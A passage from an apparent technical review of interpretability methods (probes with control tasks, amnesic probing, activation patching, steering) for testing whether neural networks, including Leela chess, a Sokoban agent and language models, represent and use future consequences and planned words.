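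A network has activations at every layer and, in a language model, at every token, and the consequence may be decodable from only some of them. Okcu and colleagues trained probes to predict an agent's position in the grid. Just before the agent wrote out its reasoning, the probes predicted the exact cell on 34.8% of held-out items and came within one cell on 95.5%. Just after the reasoning, these figures were 13.1% and 60.8%. The usual procedure is to train a separate probe at each layer and position, choose the best on a validation set, and then measure its accuracy once on a third set. The third set is needed because the best of several dozen probes will have scored well on the validation set partly by luck.

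The test set must include decisions that the agent got wrong. Sion used only decisions the model got right, which made sense for that study but would leave out the neglected items here. A probe that works on good decisions may fail on bad ones, though probes can still work on wrong answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe only on trials where a model answered wrongly. In one task, the probe recovered the right answer on 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the chance rate.

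Accuracy on the test set mixes the probe's errors with the network's, since a probe can't find a consequence that the network never computed. Two further sets of items help separate them. In the first, the network has almost certainly registered the loss. For example, an item where A brings a gain of 3 and a loss of 2 one step later belongs in this set if the agent takes A there but refuses it when the loss is 5. The proportion of items in this set on which the probe reports a loss is its hit rate, H. In the second set, whether the door locks depends on a rule the agent has not seen, so the network cannot have computed the outcome. The proportion of these items on which the probe still reports a loss is its false-alarm rate, F.

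If the probe reports a loss on a proportion r of the neglected items, and p is the proportion where the network really represented it, then r = pH + (1 − p)F, which gives

p = (r − F) / (H − F).

For instance, if the probe has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and gives a positive result on 31% of neglected items, then the network represented the loss on an estimated 30% of them. This assumes that the probe is equally sensitive to losses at both delays. If the hit rate is only slightly larger than the false-alarm rate, a small error in either makes the estimate useless.

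### Controls and the errors they catch

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label control task mentioned earlier to guard against memorization. It defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 85% on real outcomes and 80% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its score could come from memorizing items.

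The random labels should preserve any irrelevant pattern the probe might rely on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a given activation would recover a correct answer. Activations from early in the chain of reasoning recovered it more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper also trained probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes outperformed these controls by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for another. Delay could cause the same problem in a horizon test, since longer delays may come with larger boards or longer prompts. Shuffling the outcomes among items with the same delay would show whether the probe detects anything beyond the delay.

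Selectivity can mislead when the activations contain enough information to solve the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gave each distinct word a random part of speech, and one of its probes predicted these with 74.48% accuracy. By selectivity, this was the worst probe tested, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. Activations identify individual words well, so learning an arbitrary label for each word is not very hard.

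Another control uses a network with the same architecture but random weights. Its activations still contain a scrambled version of the input, so a powerful probe may be able to compute the consequence itself. If the probe does as well on this network as on the trained one, its success is not evidence that the trained network learned to compute the consequence. Barez and colleagues recommend baselines of this kind and describe a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a random network appear to carry out a chosen algorithm.

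A probe trained on the raw input, without any activations, tests whether simpler cues can predict the consequence. In Sion's main experiment, the activation probe was right on both members of a pair 2.0% of the time, while a baseline that used seven features of the prompt and the model's choice reached 19.5%. Even if the activation probe had reached 15%, far above the chance rate of about 3%, it would still have been below the 19.5% reached without activations.

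Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, show how much this control can change a claim about horizon. They had four language models write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict what kinds of event would follow, such as a change in a relationship. The probes did better than a baseline of average frequencies when predicting at least four events ahead. But they had a significant advantage over predictors trained on the text of the story so far only for the next event. With the first comparison alone, someone might have credited the models with a horizon of four events or more.

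In a fully visible puzzle, the input contains everything needed to work out the consequence, so a strong enough probe trained on the input would always succeed. A fair comparison gives the input probe and the activation probe the same capacity and tests whether the consequence is easier to extract from the activations. Limited capacity also helps keep the probe from computing the consequence itself. A linear probe can't search a game tree, for example, so when it decodes the result of a long sequence of moves from the activations, the network probably computed most of that result. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on parts of speech.

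The last control is to test the probe on new scenarios. In the locked-door example, the researcher might train the probe on rooms and test it on a task where the agent's action eventually deletes a file. If the probe fails there, it may have learned to detect features of the rooms that go with locked doors. It also helps to train the probe on losses that occur after one or two steps and test it on losses that occur after four. Success would suggest that the network represents near and distant losses in a similar way. If the probe fails, the network may not compute distant losses, or it may represent them differently.

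### Testing whether the network uses the information

All of these controls concern what a probe can decode. A usage test changes the activations and looks for a change in behavior. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed one that starts from a probe. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and let the network continue. For a single direction w, the new activations are

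h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w,

which leaves no component along w. They then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its directions as well, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

They applied the method to BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text around them. Probes decoded parts of speech with 89.5% accuracy and the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy. Removing detailed information about parts of speech reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing information about where phrases begin had practically no effect (94.0% before and 94.2% after). Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removing the property.

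Removing any large set of directions does damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random ones. For parts of speech, this reduced accuracy to 56.5%, so a good part of the original drop was unrelated to the property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that random removal did more harm than removing the property in two of three cases.

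They then tried two methods that remove far fewer directions. For each label, mean projection computes the difference between the average activation with that label and the average of the rest, then removes that direction. LEACE provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the property. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each kind of removal. The original accuracy was 94.1%.

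| Property and method | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations, original method | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical relations, mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Grammatical relations, LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Parts of speech, original method | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Parts of speech, mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Parts of speech, LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% |

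With the newer methods, random removal has almost no effect, so the remaining drop is much better evidence that BERT uses the property. That drop is far smaller than with the original method. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection because it needs less computation, though a few extreme activations can distort its averages.

For a delayed loss, this test works best on decisions where the agent avoids the loss. If erasing the direction for "the door will lock" makes the agent walk into the room, the network uses that information at least some of the time. If the agent's behavior doesn't change, the network may still use the information. Barez and colleagues point out that a network can hold the same information in several places, so erasing one copy may have no effect.

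An unchanged choice can also hide a small effect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that always gives the same answer, although the score it assigns to the other answer depends exactly on which is correct. Someone who looked only at its answers would conclude that it had lost the information. In a horizon test, the researcher should therefore record the agent's scores for A and B as well as its choice. If the gap between them narrows as the delayed loss grows from 5 to 8 to 10, the loss has some weight even though the agent takes A each time, as one would expect of a discounter.

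More recent work suggests that a probe's direction is a poor guide to which features drive behavior. Tiwari and colleagues, whose true-or-false experiment was described earlier, ranked a language model's features by how closely they matched the probe and by how strongly they affected the answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating features that ranked highly only for matching the probe shifted the probe's output about five times as much as ablating the shared features did, but changed fewer of the model's answers. Ablation changed 6.1% of answers when the researchers selected features by their match to the probe alone, and 17.6% when they also took into account how active the features were.

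Okcu and colleagues found a similar result with a language-model agent. Inserting reasoning text from a different decision largely redirected the agent's next action. Editing its activations gave only limited control, even where a probe could easily decode relevant information from them. This shows that an accurate probe may not identify where to intervene. The agent may still have used the information, since the edits may have missed other copies of it.

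### What a null result means

If the probe does no better than its controls on the neglected items, the network may not have computed the consequence, or may have computed it in a form or place the probe could not detect. The probe may also have had too few examples to learn from. Sion's study is a useful example because the first probe failed and the follow-up work examined why.

The first problem was the probe, which had to pick the right state from a list of names. It represented each name by the model's input embeddings, the fixed vectors a model assigns to tokens before processing them. With this method the probe could not even identify states given explicitly in the prompt, so its failure to find a state on the rejected branch was not evidence about foresight. When the probe instead used activations from the positions where the model had read the names, it could identify many of the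 states.

The second problem was choosing which layer to probe. A redesigned probe's results would count only if it could identify a state on the chosen branch with at least 80% accuracy. It scored 39.9% at layer 56 and 75.2% at layer 40. The amount of training data mattered just as much. Accuracy was 39.4% with about 220 training items, 62.1% with 420, and 75.2% with 850. A larger dataset raised it to 88.6%. A researcher who had stopped at the first of these scores might have concluded that the model did not represent even its chosen path.

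The model may also encode the consequence non-linearly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that a linear probe reconstructed the contents of an 11-by-11 grid with 39.1% accuracy, while a small neural network reached 75.7%. When only the more powerful probe succeeds, it may be computing part of the answer itself, so the random-network and raw-input controls matter more.

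A null result is more informative once the probe has passed such checks. Sion used a probe that had, and found 52.1% for the rejected branch, with a 95% interval from 48.0% to 55.7%. This makes it unlikely that there is a strong signal that this type of probe could detect at that position, but there could still be a weak one. Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 families of graphs would have a 35% chance of detecting a true effect of two percentage points, and decided not to run it.

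The most convincing check for a delayed consequence is to test the probe on the same event at a shorter delay. Suppose the probe reliably detects that the door will lock after one or two steps, on items where the agent takes the locking into account, but detects nothing when the door locks after four. If this holds at every layer and position, for both linear and small non-linear probes, a foresight limit becomes a plausible explanation. The null result does not establish one by itself, because the network could represent the more distant event in a different way. The evidence would be stronger if, in the behavioral control described earlier, the agent avoids the room once the prompt states the consequence.

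## Future moves inside game-playing networks

In a game with fixed rules, a computer can work out where a move leads. Researchers can therefore check a probe's output against the true future, then change the activations to test whether the network uses what the probe decoded. They have done this with a strong chess network and with a small agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. These experiments tested whether the networks look ahead at all. They were not designed to explain short-sighted choices, so they provide only some parts of a combined test.

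### The third move of a chess puzzle

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search program, so any lookahead found had to come from the network itself. The network takes a single board position and gives a probability to every legal move. Even without search, it plays far better than most amateurs.

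Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A language model splits text into tokens and computes separate activations for each one. Leela treats the 64 squares of the board as its tokens. The final score of a move depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might similarly store future moves in the activations at the squares they involve.

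"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with one winning move and a recorded best line of play for both sides. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the checkmate is the third move. The paper discarded any puzzle where a much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve it. It also kept only puzzles where Leela, the network it studied, gave each of the solver's moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was easy to predict, which left about 22,500.

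The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers made a corrupted version by adding, removing or moving a single piece. They chose a change that sharply lowered Leela's rating of the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network's output. They then patched activations from the corrupted version into the original position, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

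At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the corrupted square, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, equivalent to going from 50% to 37%. The third move's target mattered most in the middle layers, but the first move's target became more influential towards the end.

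The second experiment examined how information moves between the two squares. A transformer moves information between tokens through attention heads, which give a weight to every pair of tokens. One head in layer 12 often gave a large weight to the connection from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

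Jenner and colleagues also found attention heads whose weights follow the movement of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. This part of the study comes closest to testing consequences, because these heads seem to help compute what the piece could do after it lands.

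The third piece of evidence is a probe modeled on the layer-12 head. For each square y, the probe computes the score

(U h_y) · (V h₁) + c,

where h_y and h₁ are the activations at y and at the first move's target, and the matrices U and V and the constant c are learned. The square with the highest score is the probe's prediction for the target of the third move. On puzzles it had not trained on, the probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

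This study has much of what a combined test needs. Chess analysis confirms the future move, a probe can decode it, and interventions show that information about it affects the present choice. But Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so they could not observe neglect, and the probe's 92% accuracy does not measure how well it would work on Leela's mistakes. The restriction was reasonable, since there was little reason to expect the best line in the activations when Leela missed it. Later work examines puzzles where Leela loses the solution in its last layers.

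The filtering also favored puzzles in which the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the solver had sacrificed a piece. These made up 47% of the puzzles before filtering and 83% after. The effects were generally much weaker in the other puzzles, where the single attention weight mattered less than the other 4,095 together. Success on sacrifices may therefore be weak evidence that a probe or intervention would work on a position where a player takes a pawn and loses a rook three moves later.

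It is also unclear what can be inferred about Leela's preferences from its representation of the third move. Leela learned from the results of an earlier model's searches, so it may compute later moves because they help it predict which move a search would favor, just as the network discussed earlier may compute them to predict the next move in a chess record.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

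In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments on Leela to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves. For the seventh move, they were only slightly more accurate than probes on a network with random weights, and patching that move's target square had a small effect. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's lookahead.

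This resembles a planning horizon measured from the network's internals, but it depends heavily on the position. Patching the fifth move's target had a strong effect when the third and fourth moves landed on the same square, but almost no effect when the fourth and fifth moves did. The attention head from the earlier study also mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in the other puzzles. If a combined test compared a two-step loss in one kind of position with a four-step loss in another, a difference caused by the positions could look like an effect of delay.

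Cruz also found that probes could decode the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although patching the squares of those moves had no clear effect. This is a problem for a test of neglect when the overlooked consequence is the opponent's reply. If a probe decoded the opponent's winning reply in a position that Leela got wrong, the existing patching results would give no reason to think this information could have affected Leela's choice.

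Jenner and colleagues suggest two reasons patching the opponent's reply might do nothing. The reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or removing the opponent's best reply may leave the solver's first move as good as before. Given the second reason, a better test would use a position where a tempting capture fails only because of one reply. Disrupting Leela's representation of that reply should make the capture more likely.

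Knowing what a network computes about the option it rejects also helps explain its choice. Jenner and colleagues studied only the best line. Cruz searched more than four million puzzles and found only about 600 where Leela gave each of two first moves at least 30% probability and predicted both continuations with high confidence. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that Leela considers later moves in both lines, whereas Sion's probe found little sign of the rejected branch in a language model. However, the patching effects were small, and some groups contained only a few dozen puzzles.

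In some of these positions, Leela preferred the alternative to the best move. Cruz reports that the layer-12 head still carried information back along the best line. The network may therefore have represented a better future and chosen another, but this isn't evidence of a preference limit, because Leela only slightly preferred the alternative and neither move offered an early gain that led to a later loss. Cruz also cautions that the results can't establish whether Leela is truly planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

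### How a Sokoban agent forms its plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A push that quickly gets one box onto a target can make the level unsolvable. Sokoban therefore has the conflict that a horizon test needs, between a small early reward and a larger later loss.

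Guez and colleagues introduced the agent, known as DRC, in 2019. It is a recurrent network, which carries activations forward from one step of the game to the next. The version later researchers studied most closely has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. Its designers gave it no search algorithm or explicit model of the game. It learned from reward alone, an approach known as model-free reinforcement learning.

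Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained two kinds of linear probe on this agent. For each square of the grid, one predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also answer "never". The network's activations have the same layout as the grid, so each probe needed only the 32 activations at the square in question. The probes far outperformed versions trained on the raw picture of the level, the input control described in the previous section.

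Combining the predictions for all the squares gives a map of the agent's plan, which changed from tick to tick. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the early plan was to push a box down a corridor by the shortest route, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the plan had changed to a longer route that left the level solvable.

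Bush and colleagues interpret such changes as the agent evaluating its plans. The change of route suggests that the blocked corridor had some influence, but their probes decoded only the routes, not whether a push would make the level unsolvable. Their labels also came from what the agent later did, so a box that is stuck for good and a box the agent has no reason to move would both be labeled "never".

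### What extra thinking time changed

Researchers can give the agent more time by showing it the same position repeatedly without carrying out its moves. When Bush and colleagues did this for five steps, or 15 ticks, the decoded plan matched the agent's later actions more closely. They also examined copies of the agent saved during training and found that the copies in which the probes worked well were the ones that solved more levels when given extra time.

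In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that giving the agent six extra thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it was greedier without it, putting the first box on a target about four steps too early.

These failures seem to come from limited foresight. Extra thinking time gives the network more computation without changing its weights, so a fixed preference for early rewards would not explain why its choices improved. The rewards also suggest limited foresight. The agent received 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 0.1 per step. Training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so a reward of 10 after 30 steps is still worth about 4. An agent that foresaw the blocked level and discounted at the training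 rate would have little reason to take the 1 first, especially as it could also earn that 1 later. The result fits Gabaix and Laibson's prediction that apparent impatience should shrink with more time to think.

The agent also sometimes gained time to plan by walking in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though each step carried a penalty of 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan was worse than usual when these cycles began and improved faster during them. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The cycles usually seem to have improved the plan for a small penalty, though from behavior alone they might look like confusion. This doesn't mean that the agent weighed the penalty against the benefit each time. A probe could barely detect whether the agent was in a cycle, and training may have made pacing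 a habit.

For a combined test, the thinking-time experiment has an advantage over the chess work because it includes levels that the agent fails. The researchers could compare failure and success on the same level and link the difference to how much the network computed. But they reported the improvement in the plans as an average over many levels. To show that the agent made a particular bad push because the network didn't represent a consequence, they would have to try to decode that consequence just before the push, with and without the extra thinking time.

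### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues used steering to test whether the decoded plan controls behavior. Their linear probe has a vector for each possible answer, such as "left" or "never", and they added the chosen vector to the activations at a square.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without editing, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In the last layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. For box routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The edits were less effective in the first layer, where the success rate for box routes was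 56.2%, compared with 31.5% for random vectors.

Researchers also tried edits that encouraged the best play in levels the agent normally can't solve. These edits come closer to testing for neglect. If the agent solves a level once the right plan is inserted, it can act on that plan, and it probably failed originally because it hadn't formed it. If it still makes the bad push, having the plan isn't enough for it to solve the level.

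Taufeeque and colleagues used harder levels and a more precise edit, which changed the activations only as much as needed to reach a chosen probe score. They trained similar probes and found that edits based on the box-movement probe changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, compared with 7.1% for the agent-movement probe. The probes' F1 scores, which combine how many of a probe's predictions are right with how many true cases it finds, were closer, at 86.4% and 72.3%.

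Some edits failed because the agent often did not push a box against a wall if it would later have to move the box away. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also counted an edit as successful if it could produce any of the three other directions without an obvious dead end. By this measure, box edits worked in 82.5% of cases and agent edits in 20.7%. This behavior around walls is a sign that later consequences influence the agent's moves, though the agent could instead have learned a general rule about walls.

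The box-movement probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This does not establish a planning horizon of 50 steps, because the edits that tested causation changed the plan at the current square of the box, target or agent, and so mainly tested control over the next move. To show that a push 50 steps away affects the present choice, researchers would have to change only that distant part of the plan and see whether the next move changes, much as Jenner and colleagues did for the third move in chess.

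### Path channels and the missing cost

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found that they could read the same trained network's plan without a probe (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). The network's activations form 96 grids, called channels. Many of these are path channels, where a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from there. When the researchers erased what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered the rate by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

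They repeated the editing test by changing these channels directly. The table compares their scores with the best-case scores from the earlier probes.

| What the researchers edited | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|
| Agent movement, using a probe | 20.7% |
| Agent movement, using path channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Box movement, using path channels | 86.3% |
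| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Next action, across the whole grid | 99.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes scored lower because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Agent-movement channels score lower than box channels partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The channels for the next action score highest but are the least useful for studying foresight. They encode the decision itself, so changing them would alter a short-sighted agent's behavior too.

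The network uses partly different channels for the near and distant future. Some mainly predict moves within about 10 steps, and others predict moves about 10 to 50 steps away. If two boxes will pass through the same square at different times, a long-term channel can store the second push until the first is over. This illustrates the earlier problem with training a probe on short delays and testing it on long ones.

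The path channels also show a limit on the agent's foresight. The agent trained on 10-by-10 grids, and on much larger ones its plan faded as it spread away from the boxes and targets. It could solve a simple zigzag level on a 15-by-15 grid but not on a 16-by-16 one. When it failed, the path to the target was missing from its activations. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. A combined test is meant to detect this kind of match between internal plans and behavior, although these levels don't tempt the agent with an early reward.

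Representing a future move is different from representing its penalty, as the Sokoban network shows. Each step lowers the agent's reward by 0.1, and the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, which suggests that it compares their total penalties. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly formed plans for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each plan needed two more squares to reach the target, the agent took the longer route. It took the shorter route when the longer plan needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two.

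The values in the path channels therefore do not record how long a plan is. Routes grow by about one square per operation, so a short one normally connects first and then suppresses its rivals. This makes the agent act as if it disliked extra steps. The experiment supports a simple explanation for why the agent took the 13-square route, which is that the extra length played no part in the comparison. Decoding that route and seeing the agent take it is therefore not enough to show that the agent knew about the extra steps and didn't mind them.

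The network does estimate total future reward in a separate output, which it used during training. The researchers think it probably makes this estimate by counting the squares in its plan. In the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues searched for separate values attached to competing plans and found none. A network can therefore contain the information needed to calculate a route's length, and even use it to estimate total reward, without any sign that the agent uses it to choose between routes.

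A Sokoban test of neglect would need a probe for the loss itself. The label could be whether the level will still be solvable after the agent's next push, which a search program can often determine. As in the locked-door example, only some of the agent's pushes should lead to the loss. If the probe detected the coming dead end only after extra thinking steps, and the agent then stopped making the push, the natural explanation would be a foresight limit. If the probe detected the dead end from the start and the agent pushed anyway, researchers would still have to find out whether that information could affect the decision.

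## Planned words and answers inside language models

A language model writes one token at a time and learns mainly by predicting the next one, but it can prepare for words it will write later. Researchers have studied this mostly with rhymes and short answers, where they know in advance roughly which word has to appear and where. A planned word resembles a delayed consequence in that a later event can influence a present choice.

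### Two conditions for a plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* says that a model plans a word if it has an early representation of the word that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to write the word later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write the words that lead up to it (backward planning). For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning only, because the representation probably plays no part in choosing the word in between, "is", which would be the same for any capital.

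Backward planning is closer to what a horizon test measures, because the later event affects an earlier choice. An agent that represents a coming loss but ignores it is like a model that represents a later word but doesn't adapt the words before it.

### A rhyme and an article

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They trained a second network to re-express the model's computation as many features. Only a few features are active at once, and ideally each represents one concept.

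Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe in *What's the plan?* what happened when the researchers changed these features. Suppressing "rabbit" produced the line "His hunger was a powerful habit". Adding features for "green" made the model end the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme. The first intervention is evidence of both kinds of planning, since the words before the rhyme changed along with the rhyme. But the evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model, and Maar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't reproduce it.

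*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studied a simpler case in the open Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes the noun. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the description activates features for "accountant". These activate features that promote writing that word, which then activate features that promote "an".

To test this chain, the researchers took items where a model chose the right article and set the features for the planned noun to zero, which made "an" less likely. On items the model got wrong, they multiplied the same features by five, which made "an" much more likely. Multiplying random features did not help. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". "A" was correct for 353 of the 458 descriptions, so a model that always wrote "a" would score 77% without planning.

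To test whether the features for "accountant" promote "an" directly because the two words often occur together, the researchers boosted those features again while holding all other features fixed. This reduced accuracy as often as it improved it, so most of the effect must pass through the features in between. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible in a second task, where the number of dogs drops from five to one and the model has to write "there is 1" rather than "there are 1".

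Some of the smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog". When the researchers supplied the right verb, every model gave the right number, so the small models could do the subtraction. They may have chosen the verb before doing it, or done it first but not used the result. In the article task, far fewer features for the planned noun were active when the 4B and 8B models failed than when they succeeded. Boosting the active features often corrected the article. In those failures, the later word seems to have been represented too weakly to override the usual choice. A researcher with only a probe might have classed these failures as "represented but neglected", although a preference for earlier outcomes did not cause them.

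### How planning changes with model size

In the article task, the two smallest Qwen-3 models (0.6B and 1.7B) always wrote "a". Accuracy on items that needed "an" rose steadily with model size and passed 80% at 14B. The verb task was easier, and the 8B model already made no mistakes on it. With Spanish articles, even the larger models chose "la" less than 60% of the time when it was correct.

The models planned less when writing couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one, the model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the second line and had the steered model fill it in. The model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme after the wording it had produced under steering than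 after the original wording. The rhyme features therefore influenced the last word and changed some of the words before it, but those earlier changes did little to prepare for the rhyme.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to learn backward planning. During training, the model predicts each token of an existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a", the text still supplies "an" before the noun, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan. This would apply to many language-model agents, so results from text prediction may underestimate their foresight.

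Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1B to 32B parameters. They collected first lines that ended in each of ten rhymes. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they added the difference between the two rhymes' average activations at a single token near the end of the line. One first line ended in "a bird's wing", and Gemma2 9B continued it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme under steering about as often as they normally produced the original one.

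To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. If the wording of the second line prepares for a rhyme, the model should produce a word with that rhyme more often than chance. This was true of all 23 models. Lines written under steering toward a different rhyme led to that new rhyme at similar rates.

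The difference from the Qwen-3 couplet result may be due to the test. In the earlier experiment, the first line and the steering were still in place when the model supplied the last word. The model could take the rhyme from them, which would hide a modest contribution from the wording. Removing the first line makes such a contribution easier to see.

Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions, using pairs of nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". They steered the model from one noun toward the other at the end of the question, and both the answer and the article before it shifted in all 23 models. This experiment measures whether strong steering can change the article, whereas the Qwen-3 task measures whether the model chooses the right article unaided. Evidence of planning in models from 1B upward is therefore compatible with the failures of small Qwen-3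 models.

### Where the rhyme can be decoded and where the model uses it

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared linear probes with activation patching in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with models of up to 70B parameters. As a control, they first used the probes on ordinary text to predict which token the model would write several positions later. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from word frequencies.

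In couplets, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyming word, which came eight tokens later on average, far better than a probe predicted the token eight positions ahead in ordinary text, so the early signal depended on the task. It also grew with model size. In the Gemma-3 family, a probe at the line break outperformed a probe one token later by up to 11 percentage points in the 1B model and up to 38 in the 27B model.

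Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. For example, they ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" and inserted activations from the same line ending in "fear". One patched model continued "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line used the inserted rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
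|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break for its rhyme. Around layer 30, rhyme information moved there from the last word, mostly through five attention heads. Patching the route through those heads changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, compared with 63% when Ma and Rui replaced all activations at the line break in the best single layer. The other models continued to rely on the rhyme word. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, a probe could decode the rhyme at the line break, but changing the activations there had almost no effect. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, but steering with a larger set gave the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

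Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The last word already determines the rhyme, so changing its activations is much like changing the word in the prompt. The second line would adapt to the new sound even if the model had not yet chosen a word to end it. The question-answering results are stronger evidence of foresight because the model has to work out the answer rather than copy a sound.

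### Why other studies find little foresight

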